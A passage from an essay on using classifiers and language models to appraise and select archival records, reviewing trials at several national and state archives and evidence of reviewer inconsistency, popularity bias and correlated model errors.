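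Grossman and Cormack then examined legal documents on which a senior lawyer had overruled the original reviewer. They judged that the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90 percent of cases, and that only about 5 percent were open to argument. Most of the disagreement was therefore human error. But when Grossman re-judged ten of her own rulings without seeing her earlier answers, she confirmed only five. Cormack had picked those ten because he disagreed with her or thought the answer arguable, so the result is a poor measure of her usual error rate.

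Legal reviewers have written guidelines for a particular request, which in one example specified when a joke about football counted as relevant. Christman had retention schedules, which also settle many cases. Keeping an announcement about doughnuts in the break room, for example, would surely be a slip. But he described his final review as "challenging", and Cormack and Grossman took this to mean that many of the disputed emails were hard to classify, not that he had misjudged them at random. His third opinion of a borderline email is no more a correction than his second was, yet the recall and precision figures are all calculated as if it were the truth.

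The problem would be worse for historical significance. Booms argued that records have no value apart from what people give them, and if he was right, there may be no underlying correct answer. An archive could still measure recall on the records that repeated reviews agree about and report the disputed ones separately. It could also keep everything that either review picked. By the paper's estimates, that would have meant keeping about 197,000 of Kaine's emails instead of 147,000, or a third more. That increase seems modest, and the archive would not have to decide which of Christman's opinions was correct.

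### Flaws that a system can learn

Re-reading can reveal inconsistency but not a bias that the reviewer has every time. Suppose an archivist always marks emails from members of the public as non-records. He will probably do so again two years later, so the overlap could be 100 percent even though every one of those emails is lost.

Cormack and Grossman make a related point about testing systems against human answers, which always contain flaws. A system can't reproduce random flaws, because they have no pattern to learn, but it can reproduce systematic ones if it has similar flaws itself. When scores are already high, a further gain may only mean that the system has copied more of the reviewer's habits. In the invented example, a system that kept the public's emails would score worse than one that rejected them.

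The second look would not help either, because it happens only when the person and the system disagree. If both reject the public's emails, nobody looks at them again.

Cormack and Grossman argue that their results contradict the saying "garbage in, garbage out". On one topic in the standard test collection, one reviewer would have found only 34 percent of the relevant documents and another 59 percent, yet the system ranked the documents about equally well after learning from either. This is good evidence that a system can overcome scattered mistakes, but not that it can overcome a consistent prejudice, because its training data would lack the correct answers it needs.

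Real disagreements can also follow a pattern. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) describes two attorneys who judged whether each of 447 paragraphs of government records fell under an exemption that protects internal deliberations. They disagreed about 75 paragraphs, and the same attorney applied the exemption in 69 of those. Many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points for officials' public appearances, and the law on such documents was unsettled. A system trained on either attorney's decisions would have learned that attorney's view of talking points as if it were a rule.

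### Do archivists agree with one another?

Different people usually agree with each other less than one person agrees with himself. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collected overlaps of 16 to 35 percent for pairs of professional reviewers, compared with Christman's 60 to 81 percent. But those reviewers were retired intelligence analysts and legal staff working on other tasks, so archivists might agree more often or less often.

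No published study seems to have asked several archivists to appraise the same records independently, and the nearest attempts measured something else. Between 1993 and 1995, Anne Gilliland built an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, to appraise university email. In *Designing Expert Systems for Archival Evaluation and Processing of Computer Mediated Communications*, Gilliland (2016) recalls interviewing eight authorities on appraisal and condensing their views into 45 principles. Only two of the principles came from all eight, partly because she had chosen people from different traditions and types of archive. This does not show that the eight would have kept different emails, since people who explain their decisions differently may still make the same ones.

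An earlier project came close to testing decisions. Frank Boles and Julia Marks Young wrote 38 appraisal questions with numerical scores, and several archives tried them. Sink (1990), in *Appraisal*, reports that most of the staff at the New York Public Library hated scoring collections. Each person scored a different one, so the exercise could not show whether two archivists would give the same collection the same score. Sink regretted that the library had not used the questions to find out where its staff disagreed and to make their decisions more consistent.

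Office staff often make the earliest decisions, and their standard is no more stable. In *Appraisal of government records*, Vanden Bosch (2022) interviewed Canadian federal employees and asked them to think aloud while judging records. They were supposed to decide whether a record had business value, but they kept returning to whether they might find it useful themselves. Several called such decisions subjective. They agreed that newcomers made worse ones, yet some units gave the work to students and temporary staff. The study did not measure how often employees disagreed, but it suggests that a system trained on their filing would partly learn what was convenient for each employee.

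### Language models as reviewers

Language models are not fully consistent either. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared people and models at choosing studies for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. A researcher, a team of four assistants and several language models each screened the same 1,131 titles and abstracts. The researcher, the team and two runs of GPT-5.4 all kept between 42 and 45 percent of the records and found about 82 to 83 percent of the studies that proved eligible. (The true figures may be lower, since nobody checked the full text of studies that had been ruled out early.)

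Two GPT-5.4 runs with the same instructions disagreed about 94 records. Of the 316 eligible studies, 29 were kept in only one run, so the overlap was at least 82 percent. That is well above Christman's 60 percent, although he had waited two years and was doing a different task. Since the two runs found almost the same number of eligible studies, each missed about 14 or 15 that the other kept. An archive that ran the model once could therefore lose about one worthwhile record in 22 that another run would have saved. Running it twice and keeping every record selected by either run would recover many of these, but not the records that both runs rejected.

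Human disagreement can also easily distort a machine's score. The law firm Redgrave tested a language model on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry and reported that it found 88 percent of the relevant ones, against 64 percent for an older learning system. In their 2026 paper, Cormack and Grossman point out that junior lawyers had the final say over the older system's picks but not over the language model's. The lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert judging the results considered relevant. When the lawyers had the final say over both systems' picks, the language model found 60 percent. The older system found 97 percent when the lawyers reviewed neither system's picks, although it had selected about three-quarters of the collection.

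In the same data, the language model's picks overlapped with the expert's by 42 percent on a strict setting, compared with 32 percent for the junior lawyers. On a lenient setting, the model's overlap was only 28 percent. These figures come from a sample in which the expert found just 73 relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman's objection to the original comparison is sound, although they were not neutral, since they had developed one of the methods they compared with the language model.

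Reviewing a scientific paper comes closer to judging importance than checking whether a document answers a legal request. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three language models, since replaced by newer ones, on 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The organisers had rejected a third of the papers, accepted a third as posters and chosen a third for talks, which are more prestigious. All three models could tell accepted papers from rejected ones, but none reproduced the distinction between talks and posters found in the human reviewers' ratings. If the same is true of records, a model might be able to remove obvious junk but not choose the best 3 percent of what remains.

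## Trials of machine-assisted selection in archives

In most trials of software that learns to select records, people and the software sort the same records, and researchers count how often their answers match. A high score means that the software can repeat decisions people have already made. These trials did not try to measure whether those decisions keep what later readers will need.

### Keeping email by rank

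The simplest method selects email by the account holder's position rather than by its content. Under the US government's Capstone approach, an agency lists its senior positions and permanently keeps the email of whoever holds them, after removing spam, personal messages and other clutter. It deletes everyone else's email after seven years, or after three for support staff, unless someone marks a message to be kept longer. The approach needs no training data, and anyone can see why an account was kept. The email of more than 19,500 positions across the government is designated permanent, according to NARA's *GRS 6.1, Email and Other Electronic Messages Managed Under a Capstone Approach* (2026), a draft revision of the rules.

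Capstone assumes that important business reaches senior officials. It often does, but the State Department cable about hiring gay people shows how the assumption can fail, because the subject was routine personnel business in the 1970s. The draft rules' category for heads of major offices excludes those who run administrative functions such as human resources. An email on a similar subject today might survive only if it reached a more senior account or somebody noticed at the time that it mattered.

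Agencies also apply the rule inconsistently. NARA reviewed more than 550 of their submissions and found that they had interpreted the ten categories of position differently. Agencies may extend the schedule to text and chat messages, and 55 percent said they had. When NARA checked, 47 percent of those answers were wrong, according to its *Federal Agency Records Management 2024 Annual Report*.

Under NARA's *Draft General Records Schedule for Agency Review* (2026), an estimated 10 percent fewer positions would have their email kept permanently. Agencies had until 7 August to comment. Part of the cut would come from letting agencies exclude assistants and office heads if they can document that these employees' email is "substantially captured" in a superior's account. The FBI once made a similar claim about its field office files, and it proved wrong. A subordinate's account could contain the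 drafts and objections behind a decision that the superior saw only in its final form.

Rules based on message type also miss significant email. In *Email as cultural heritage resource*, Cocciolo (2016) studied email at an art museum and found that sent mail was almost always significant. But keeping only sent mail missed significant correspondence, and so did keeping sent mail plus the incoming messages that staff had answered or forwarded.

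### Learning from the text

In *Assisting the appraisal of e-mail records with automatic classification*, Vellino and Alberts (2016) studied how eight records management experts judged email, then trained classifiers on 846 messages from two of the experts' mailboxes, each labelled by whether it had value for the organisation's business. The classifiers reproduced the experts' decisions with what the researchers called a reasonably high degree of accuracy. They relied mainly on the words in the subject line and body, and much less on the sender.

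This is only modest evidence against selecting email by rank alone, because both mailboxes belonged to records experts, and a message can be useful to an office this year without having lasting value. Vellino and Alberts suggested building such a classifier into an organisation's records system.

### A score of 97 percent in New South Wales

The state archive of New South Wales, Australia, ran two pilots in which software sorted files into the classes of a retention schedule. It had considered a Microsoft cloud service, but iTnews' *NSW State Archives turned off by Microsoft cognitive terms* reports that the archive objected to terms that would have let Microsoft keep the data. The team instead wrote about 100 lines of code and ran it on the archive's own computers.

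NSW State Archives' *Case Study* (2018) describes the first pilot, which began with 42,653 files from a government department. Archivists and the department's staff had already reviewed the folders and identified 12,369 files to keep permanently. The team used the 8,784 of those files whose text it could easily extract. It trained the software on three-quarters of them and tested it on the rest. The best version chose the right class, out of 23, for 84 percent of the test files.

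But all 23 classes were permanent, and people had separated the valuable files from the worthless ones before the test began. The software's correct answers were therefore no evidence that it could make that distinction itself, and its mistakes would not have led to any files being destroyed.

For the second pilot, the Department of Premier and Cabinet supplied a larger collection, and the first run had an F1 score of 0.97. In a second *Case Study* (2018), the archive explains that it distrusted this result because almost two-thirds of the files belonged to one class, so software could have labeled that many correctly by putting every file in that class. Without that class, the score fell to 0.62. It rose only to 0.70 when the team also dropped every class with fewer than 200 files.

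The archive concluded that people would have to classify many digital records by hand before software could save them the work. The two pilots did not answer its other question, whether such a tool could fit the state's record-keeping rules.

### Five million messages in Illinois

The Illinois State Archives and the University of Illinois gathered the email of senior state officials, then used a classifier in software made for lawsuits to pick out the messages worth keeping. *Case Study 3* (West, 2017) reports that nearly half of the 62 accounts the archive obtained permission to collect in 2015 had already disappeared, so the largest loss may have happened before the software ran.

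The project eventually collected 5.3 million messages from 68 officials. COPTR's *Appraise email and other large, unstructured text collections*, an entry in a registry of digital preservation tools, sets out the method:

1. A person labels a sample of, for example, 1,000 documents as archival or not. This control sample serves only to test the software.
2. The person labels another 200 or so, and the software learns from them.
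3. The software scores the control sample. The team finds the cut-off score that would catch 95 percent of the archival documents in it, and checks how accurate the software is at that point.
4. If the accuracy is below 80 percent, the person labels more training documents and the team tries again.
5. The software then scores the whole collection. The archive keeps everything at or above the cut-off and discards the rest, apart from basic details such as sender, date and subject.

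The software selected 2.4 million messages and attachments, of which 1.4 million were archival and 1 million were not. It correctly rejected 2.2 million and wrongly rejected 70,000. Its recall was therefore 1.4/1.47, or 0.95, and its precision was 1.4/2.4, or 0.58. The review took about 50 hours and covered about 0.1 percent of the documents.

When the team set the cut-off at 95 percent recall, it in effect accepted the loss of 70,000 archival items. That figure is an estimate, since nobody read millions of messages to check it. If the control sample had 1,000 documents, only about 310 would have been archival, and the true loss could be roughly 40,000 to 110,000 because of sampling error alone.

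The results also provide a rare measurement of Capstone. By these figures, less than a third of what the team found in the senior officials' accounts was archival, so an archive that keeps whole accounts keeps mostly non-archival material. Keeping whole accounts may still be the safer choice, because it loses nothing from them.

Kaczmarek and West, in *Email Preservation at Scale*, thought the reviewers might be the biggest obstacle. Reviewers disagreed with one another about which messages were too sensitive to release, and changed their own minds over days, weeks and months. Every change in the criteria, however subtle, affected the software's accuracy. West's *Processing Capstone Email Using Predictive Coding* lists "Augmented not automated appraisal" as the project's first lesson.

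### The UK's AI for Selection study

Kuppili Venkata and colleagues at the UK's National Archives tested machine-assisted selection on a decision that the first New South Wales pilot left out: whether to keep a file at all. The test used 118,677 files from the archive's own office records, left after a check for sensitive material. Each file had one of 20 retention labels, four of which meant permanent preservation. Five outside suppliers and an in-house team worked on the files. The archive asked the suppliers to use only the text of the files, because folder names would have made the task too easy and real collections from the 1990s often lack useful ones.

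The in-house team tested its classifiers on 18,767 files, of which 4,296 were labelled permanent. Its methods included naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate clue, and logistic regression, which can allow for words that tend to occur together.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Wrongly kept | Worth keeping but lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping nothing | 77% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 4,296 |
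| Naive Bayes | 84% | 0.98 | 0.30 | about 30 | about 3,010 |
| Logistic regression | 96% | 0.93 | 0.90 | about 290 | about 430 |

(The counts follow from the published precision and recall. The first row is a calculation, for comparison.)

Naive Bayes classified 84 percent of the files correctly but would have discarded 70 percent of those worth keeping. Destroying every file would have been only seven percentage points less accurate. Logistic regression did far better and, to the researchers' surprise, also outperformed all five suppliers' products.

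The comparison with the suppliers' products was uneven, however. The product with the lowest F1 score was trained on only 6 percent of the files, because someone had to label them by hand through its interface, while the in-house tool was trained on 96 percent. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues point out that 6 percent is closer to what a real department could manage, and that a department able to label tens of thousands of files by hand might not need the software.

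Even the best result is hard to apply to other collections. Nearly a quarter of the test files were labeled permanent, whereas departments have usually kept only a few percent of their paper. Logistic regression kept about 2 percent of the files that the archive did not want. With the same error rates, in a collection of 1,000 files with 30 worth keeping, it would keep 27 of those and about 19 others, so precision would fall from 0.93 to 0.58.

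The labels were rough because each file took its label from its folder. An invitation to lunch filed in a permanent folder would count as worth keeping, and a classifier that rejected it would score lower. One permanent class, number 06, had hardly any files. Software with so few examples to learn from might never select that class and so discard every record in it, with little effect on overall recall.

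The archive also had 50,697 unlabelled files from an untidy shared drive. A decision tree, which sorts files through a series of simple tests, used details such as file type and size to mark 32 for permanent preservation. Staff checked these and agreed with all 32. This is very weak evidence about recall, because any permanent files that the tree missed would be among the other 50,665.

Kuppili Venkata and colleagues had no figures for human reviewers, so they could not judge whether a recall of 0.90 was good. The nearest comparison is probably the 0.89 achieved by the archivist who re-read Governor Kaine's emails, although he was sorting different records by different rules. The study recommended a set of tools to help experts select records, with people keeping control. The National Archives now offers departments an assessment of how ready they are for digital selection. Its *Digital ASSR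 Maturity Assessment Tool Introduction Document* (2025) explains that the assessment recommends steps in governance and leaves the choice of methods open.

### New Zealand, before and after language models

Archives New Zealand ran a small trial in 2022 with Microsoft and Amazon, which worked for free. Its *Archives in the cloud* (2024) describes the data as about 1,400 records of how one ministry prepared its computers for the year 2000. Officials had already matched the records to retention classes. Microsoft's partner chose the right class for 35 to 45 percent of records after training on 100 documents, and for 75 to 85 percent after training on 1,000. Amazon's fifth version reached 88 percent. These are good results for a few weeks' work, but records from a single project probably resemble one another more than a whole ministry's would.

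Archives New Zealand also wanted to find records of interest to Māori. The software could detect Māori subject headings and the names of iwi (tribes), but it could not determine whether a record mattered to Māori. A word like "tikanga", meaning custom, might appear hundreds of times with different relevance each time. The archive planned to continue with the classes of routine record that all agencies share, and to involve Māori in deciding what is of interest to them.

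In 2023, Chinese researchers introduced ArcGPT, a language model built for archival work. One of its test tasks was to predict how long an archive should keep a record, so this model too was learning decisions people had already made.

A later trial at Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, used a general language model. The museum had to match 32,000 records of its own operations, dating back to 1865, to the classes in its retention schedules. Most of the records are on paper, so the software worked from catalogue entries. In *Can AI appraise Te Papa’s public records?*, Watkins and Twist report that they first tried matching words, which failed because the catalogue and the schedules used different vocabularies. Even shared words could be ambiguous, since a "donation" might be money or an object for the collection.

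Watkins and Twist then gave the schedules to an OpenAI model and asked it for the best class for each record, with a confidence level and reasons. At first the model confidently returned classes that did not exist, or mixed the definitions of several. Results improved greatly when they replaced the nested schedules with a flat table. They also wrote clearer instructions, added hints based on keywords and limited the text the model received. A script checked that each class existed and reran the model if it didn't.

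The success rate rose to about 75 percent. A batch of 1,000 records took three and a half hours and cost about NZ$12. At those rates the whole job would have cost less than NZ$400 and put about 8,000 records in the wrong class.

Te Papa decided not to go ahead, mainly because a record's class determines which institution holds it, which can affect how researchers use it. The museum would keep a record that the model classed as "research", while a very similar record classed as "agency history" would go to the national archive. Neither record would be destroyed. Watkins and Twist concluded that the model did not take this wider context into account and that people had to make the judgment.

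After discussing cultural and privacy concerns with the museum's curator of Māori knowledge, Watkins and Twist had withheld provenance notes and the names of associated people and places from the model. The precaution was sensible, but it may have removed some of the context that the model lacked.

### Correcting last year's model

The trials described so far all treated the right answers as fixed. The US State Department could not do this when it tested machine learning on declassification, the decision whether to release a secret record. Its reviewers check diplomatic cables after 25 years, and what was harmless to release one year may be sensitive the next. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the review programme, describes the test in Perspectives on History (2023).

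The department trained a model on decisions its reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. It then compared the model's recommendations for the 1997 cables with reviewers' decisions from 2022. The model, which the department had designed to be cautious, matched the reviewers' decisions 99.29 percent of the time when it recommended release and 81.43 percent of the time when it recommended continued secrecy.

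The department retrained the model before using it on the 1998 cables, because those cables covered new subjects and security concerns had changed between 2020 and 2023. Reviewers read a sample of the 1998 cables by hand, and data scientists adjusted the model to match their decisions. The model then sorted all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes. It recommended 72,891 for release and 1,427 for continued secrecy, and left 47,218 undecided. About 520 of the release recommendations would be wrong at the error rate from the 1997 test, and people were checking the results. The department estimated that it saved more than 60 percent of the labour.

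Charlston gives no score for the model without retraining, so it isn't clear how much the correction helped. The procedure is still good for any decision that depends on current concerns, because the people who have those concerns can label a new sample. An archive can't use it to predict historical significance, because the readers of 2060 would have to label the sample.

Some mistakes are easier to correct in declassification than in disposal, because a later reviewer can release a cable that the model wrongly withheld.

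### Applying a schedule and judging significance

Applying a records schedule means working out which class a record belongs to. A second person can check the answer because most of the information needed is in the record and the schedule. An archivist judging significance has to decide why the class is worth keeping, which depends partly on what future users will want from it.

The Home Office's landing cards illustrate the difference. A classifier trained in 2010 on the department's plan for reducing paper would have marked the cards for destruction, as officials did, and would have scored 100 percent by repeating their mistake. A classifier trained on the Grigg committee's view of case files would similarly have discarded much of what family historians now want.

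The study of the 1970s cables is different because its labels came from historians who made their choices decades later. Its model reached an F1 of only 0.147, while the UK's logistic regression reached about 0.91 on the records to keep. The scores alone don't show how much of this gap is due to the difficulty of foresight, because the records worth finding were also far rarer among the cables. With the UK model's error rates, a search for the 168 chosen cables from 1979 would have produced about 6,400 false alarms and an F1 of about 0.04.

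Software already in use, such as the Cabinet Office's deletion tool, mostly applies rules. The Australian Human Rights Commission adopted a classifier that assigns records to retention classes with 80 percent accuracy, according to IDM's *Australian Human Rights Commission adopts machine learning*. The classifier initially ran alongside hand-written rules, which the commission planned to phase out as accuracy improved.

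*AI Insights*, a piece of British guidance, goes further in one respect. It proposes training AI to rate whole workspaces and email accounts on several factors, including how much the work influenced the organisation's later decisions. This would be a sensible use of hindsight, because staff could partly judge that influence for a workspace that closed ten years ago. But this factor measures importance to the organisation, and the landing cards would probably have rated low because they later mattered to the people named on them.

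The same guidance suggests that departments might one day keep a daily AI summary of staff chat messages and delete the messages. The model would then write the record as well as select what goes into it. If the summary left something out, nobody could look it up in the original messages.

### What a stronger model would change

The classifiers in the older trials worked largely from word counts. Current language models interpret text far better and would probably avoid some of the failures. For example, the first New South Wales pilot left out 3,585 of its 12,369 permanent files, mostly because the team could not easily extract their text, and newer models can read scans and images directly. Software can also now prevent a model from inventing classes, as happened at Te Papa, by restricting its answers to a fixed list, although the model may still choose the wrong class from that list.

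The UK's classifiers had to learn class 06, which is rare, from a handful of files. A language model can instead work from a written description of the class, as Te Papa's did. But an archive still needs examples to test the model, and a handful is too few to measure recall reliably.

A stronger model could score worse in a test like the UK's. If it read each file closely and rejected the lunch invitation in the permanent folder, that would count as an error because the folder was labelled permanent. People would have to judge a sample of files one by one to find out whether the model or the label was right. The Illinois reviewers' changing opinions suggest that this would not settle every case.

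Other failures have little to do with how well a model classifies messages. No model could have selected anything from the Illinois accounts that had already disappeared. Somebody also had to decide that losing one archival message in twenty was acceptable. At that level of loss, a better model would only reduce the number of non-archival messages the archive keeps.

Te Papa's objection falls between these. Staff could write down what happens to a record under each class, and a current model could probably use that information. It might also identify which uses of "tikanga" are relevant to a record's subject. But the museum and the national archive would still have to agree on who keeps the research files, and Māori would have to decide which records matter to them.

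Archives New Zealand found that software cannot apply parts of its schedules as written, because the events that trigger a decision assume a person working with paper files. Schedules like these would need rewriting before software could apply them in full. An archive might instead use a language model to guess what a rule's drafters would have wanted for a shared drive, but it would then be destroying records under a rule that nobody had approved.

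## Where systematic bias enters, and what can be measured

Most of the archive trials reported one score for a whole collection. A recall of 0.90 could mean that the software lost a tenth of every kind of valuable record, or that it kept nearly all the valuable records in English and lost most of those in Welsh. Only the second result would be systematic bias. Since archivists disagree about value, an archive has to choose a standard against which to measure this bias. Bias can enter at every step of selection, starting with the examples the system learns from.

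### Old decisions and old descriptions

Past selections are the easiest training labels to obtain, because an archive already has them. They also carry over its old biases, such as the one against case files about ordinary people. Bayeck, Colavizza and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recommendations on Using Artificial Intelligence in Archival Appraisal and Selection* that the computer scientists who build selection tools need archivists to explain which biases can arise.

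Gaps in a collection can also spoil a test for bias. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (Singh, Bhatia and Joshi, 2026) used 1,500 works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art's online catalogue to test whether an older image model rated works by women lower than works by men. The study took the artist's gender from the catalogue or inferred it from the first name, and excluded the 618 works (41 percent) for which neither was possible. The paper argues that this removed much of the anonymous domestic work, such as textiles, that women had made. Among the 743 works compared, the model showed no significant gender gap. However, gender, medium, century and shape together explained less than 2 percent of the variation in its scores, so the test may have been too crude to detect one. An archive that tests its system only on well-described records could miss bias that affects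 the others.

The office that creates a record usually also names and describes it. At Te Papa, Watkins and Twist found that many staff had described the museum's records over the years, using different vocabularies and formats. If one department's staff wrote fuller descriptions than another's, software may score that department's records higher even if they are no more valuable.

Meaningless details can affect a model's choices. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models choose among real scientific papers shown with invented authors and randomly assigned years. For GPT-5 mini, these false details accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in how often it chose each paper, with most of that coming from the invented surnames. The effect was about half as large in GPT-4.1 mini, an older model.

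### Rare classes and cut-off scores

An overall score can hide the loss of a whole rare class, such as class 06 in the UK study. If 20 of 1,000 valuable records belong to such a class, a system that loses all 20, along with 5 percent of the others, still has a recall of 0.93.

The cut-off score can make an existing bias worse. In an invented example, valuable files in English score 70 on average, and equally valuable files in Welsh score 65 because the system learned from few Welsh files. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

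| Cut-off score | Recall, English files | Recall, Welsh files |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 65 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A small difference in scores matters more when an archive keeps less. The scores are the same in every row, but a valuable Welsh file is nine-tenths as likely to survive as an English one at the lowest cut-off and only half as likely at the highest.

Two experiments suggest that a model's bias may appear only when the number of things it can choose is limited. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had five language models play a professor whom researchers ask for an article, a dataset or a CV. When a single person asked, every model agreed every time, whatever country the person came from. When the models had to choose between two people, they showed clear regional preferences. Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar pattern.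 Their models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers they were shown when there was no limit, and showed measurable preferences only when limited to ten. An archive that keeps three files in a hundred sets a much tighter limit. Asking a model about one file at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears when it has to rank them.

Filtering in stages compounds the bias. *Sifting the Digital Heap* quotes John Sheridan of the UK's National Archives, who expects archives to use a series of sieves, starting with simple tools, then language models, then experts. This saves money, but no later stage can recover what an earlier one removed. If each of three sieves keeps 95 percent of the valuable English files and 85 percent of the valuable Welsh ones, 86 percent of the English files and 61 percent of the Welsh ones survive all three, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points after the first sieve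 to about 25 after the third.

### Do language models favour what is already prominent?

A language model also inherits bias from its training text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that surviving historical texts over-represent literate people with ties to institutions, and that digitisation and model training can add to the imbalance. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, similarly point out that digitisation has often entrenched the absence of marginalised groups because institutions choose what to scan.

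No published study seems to have tested whether language models overrate archival records about prominent people or subjects. The closest studies tested language models on well-known names, disputed inventions and scientific papers.

The most direct evidence comes from the OLMo models, whose entire training text is public. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens of that text. They then asked two of the models to choose the more popular name in each of many pairs, and ranked the names from the answers. For the larger model, this ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking by frequency, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation.

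That figure is inflated because the sample combined the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent names of each type and left out the middle. The correlation was 0.51 among the frequent names and 0.31 among the rare ones. The models were also judging popularity, and frequency in text is reasonable evidence of popularity. The study does not show that the models would call a frequently mentioned person more important, and it left the study of events for later work.

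In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to historical judgment. They asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages and collected 75,896 answers. The models named Alexander Popov, the Russian claimant to the invention of radio, in 85 percent of answers in Russian but 48 percent in other languages. They named the Wright brothers and Isaac Newton in at least 98 percent of answers in any language. Overall, 4.6 percent of answers named one inventor and no rival. For insulin the figure was 23.6 percent, and the claimant most often omitted was the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. A model that rarely mentions Popov in English may also miss the significance of an English file about him, although naming someone is not the same as rating them important.

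Models also favour well-known research. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the real papers cited by ten models had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with a median of 50 to 100 in the fields concerned. This may partly reflect good judgment, since a much-cited paper is often a sensible one to cite. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) found that models were worse at recalling the coauthors of less-cited researchers and that larger models improved mainly on the highly cited ones, which is harder to attribute to good judgment.

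Alemohammad and colleagues tried to remove the influence of fame. They took 120 papers on one machine learning topic and hid their citation counts, journals and real authors. Each of eleven models was shown random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten from each set. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23 to 30 percent of the models' citations, compared with 15.6 percent if the choices had been random. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers were never cited, although each had appeared about 30 times. The models largely favoured the same papers, and GPT-5 mini's choices stayed much the same even after other models had reworded the titles and abstracts. The models tended to cite papers on core methods more than papers on applications. The experiment could not rule out that the models had absorbed researchers' opinions of these papers in training.

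The evidence of bias towards prominent people and work is mixed. In the professor experiment, three large models favoured researchers from the Global South, while two small ones favoured the Global North. The large models' preference mostly depended on national income, and was weak or absent when the two countries were equally rich. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which models strongly favoured highly cited papers but showed less bias by gender, ethnicity or country than human citations do. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether models could match different spellings of names from the Mongol world. One model did noticeably better with prominent people, but two others showed almost no such effect.

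An archive cannot assume the size or even the direction of its model's bias. Most government files concern people the model has never read about, so bias toward fame may matter only in the minority of files that mention a well-known person or event. Giving fame extra weight may be correct for some of those files, such as the high-profile tax cases that HMRC wants to keep. Bias toward certain content is probably the greater risk, because it does not depend on the model recognising anyone. A model might rate files that read like policy above files that read like routine casework, as the State Department cable about hiring did.

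### Selections that train the next system

A system's selections may become training data for the next system. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 valuable records come from one community. The system finds 60 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest, so it keeps 60 valuable records from the community and 810 from elsewhere. The community's share falls from 10 percent of all the valuable records to 6.9 percent of those kept. The community's other 40 valuable records enter the next training set labeled as not worth keeping, and nobody can correct those labels once the archive has destroyed the records.

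It isn't clear how quickly such a loop makes a bias worse. Alemohammad and colleagues repeated their experiment for twelve rounds with eight of the models, adding 120 model-written papers to the pool after each round. In the last round, the 120 real papers made up a twelfth of the pool and received 15.6 percent of the citations. The models' preferences had neither weakened nor strengthened, but each set contained fewer real papers for them to affect. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment left out two things that happen in an archive's loop. Models are retrained on their own choices, and records they ignore become less likely to appear again.

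### Five offices and one model

A single archive's bias does less damage if other institutions keep what it discards. Suppose five offices each hold a trace of the same event, and each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of missing the trace's importance and discarding it. If the reviewers err independently, the chance of losing all five traces is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 percent. If all five offices use one model and it makes the same mistake about every trace, the chance is 30 percent, more than 120 times as high.

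Even if the five decisions depend on one common judgment only a tenth of the time and are otherwise independent, the probability of losing everything is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.0024, or 3.2 percent. That is still 13 times the probability with independent reviewers.

The real figures would lie between these extremes. A model that misses a letter in one office may still flag an invoice in another, so 30 percent is an upper limit. Five people who apply the same retention schedule do not make independent errors either.

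Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many institutions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with the first formal account, in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution but leave society worse off than several less accurate, independent judges would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors.

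Using models from different suppliers may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. The paper also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each firm ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, though some of those were presumably weak applicants whom any sensible employer would have rejected.

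*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured such exclusion by group. Ten models compared pairs of invented job applicants, and an applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten usually preferred the other person. Overall, 17.3 percent of applicants were excluded, with rates ranging from 12.2 to 21.7 percent depending on race, gender and age. Older applicants were excluded most often. Much of the agreement was legitimate, since the models were responding to skills and experience, but these do not explain the gap between groups with the same qualifications.

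Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. An employer who loses the top candidate to a rival hires the next on the list. They accept that the argument fails if every employer hires anyone above a fixed score, because more people would then be hired if employers used different algorithms.

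Archives are closer to that second case. When one archive keeps a record of an event, others can still keep records of the same event. Five archives using the same model could therefore fill their shelves with evidence of the same things. This makes the worry about exclusion stronger for archives than for the job market.

### Is a biased model easier to correct than a biased archivist?

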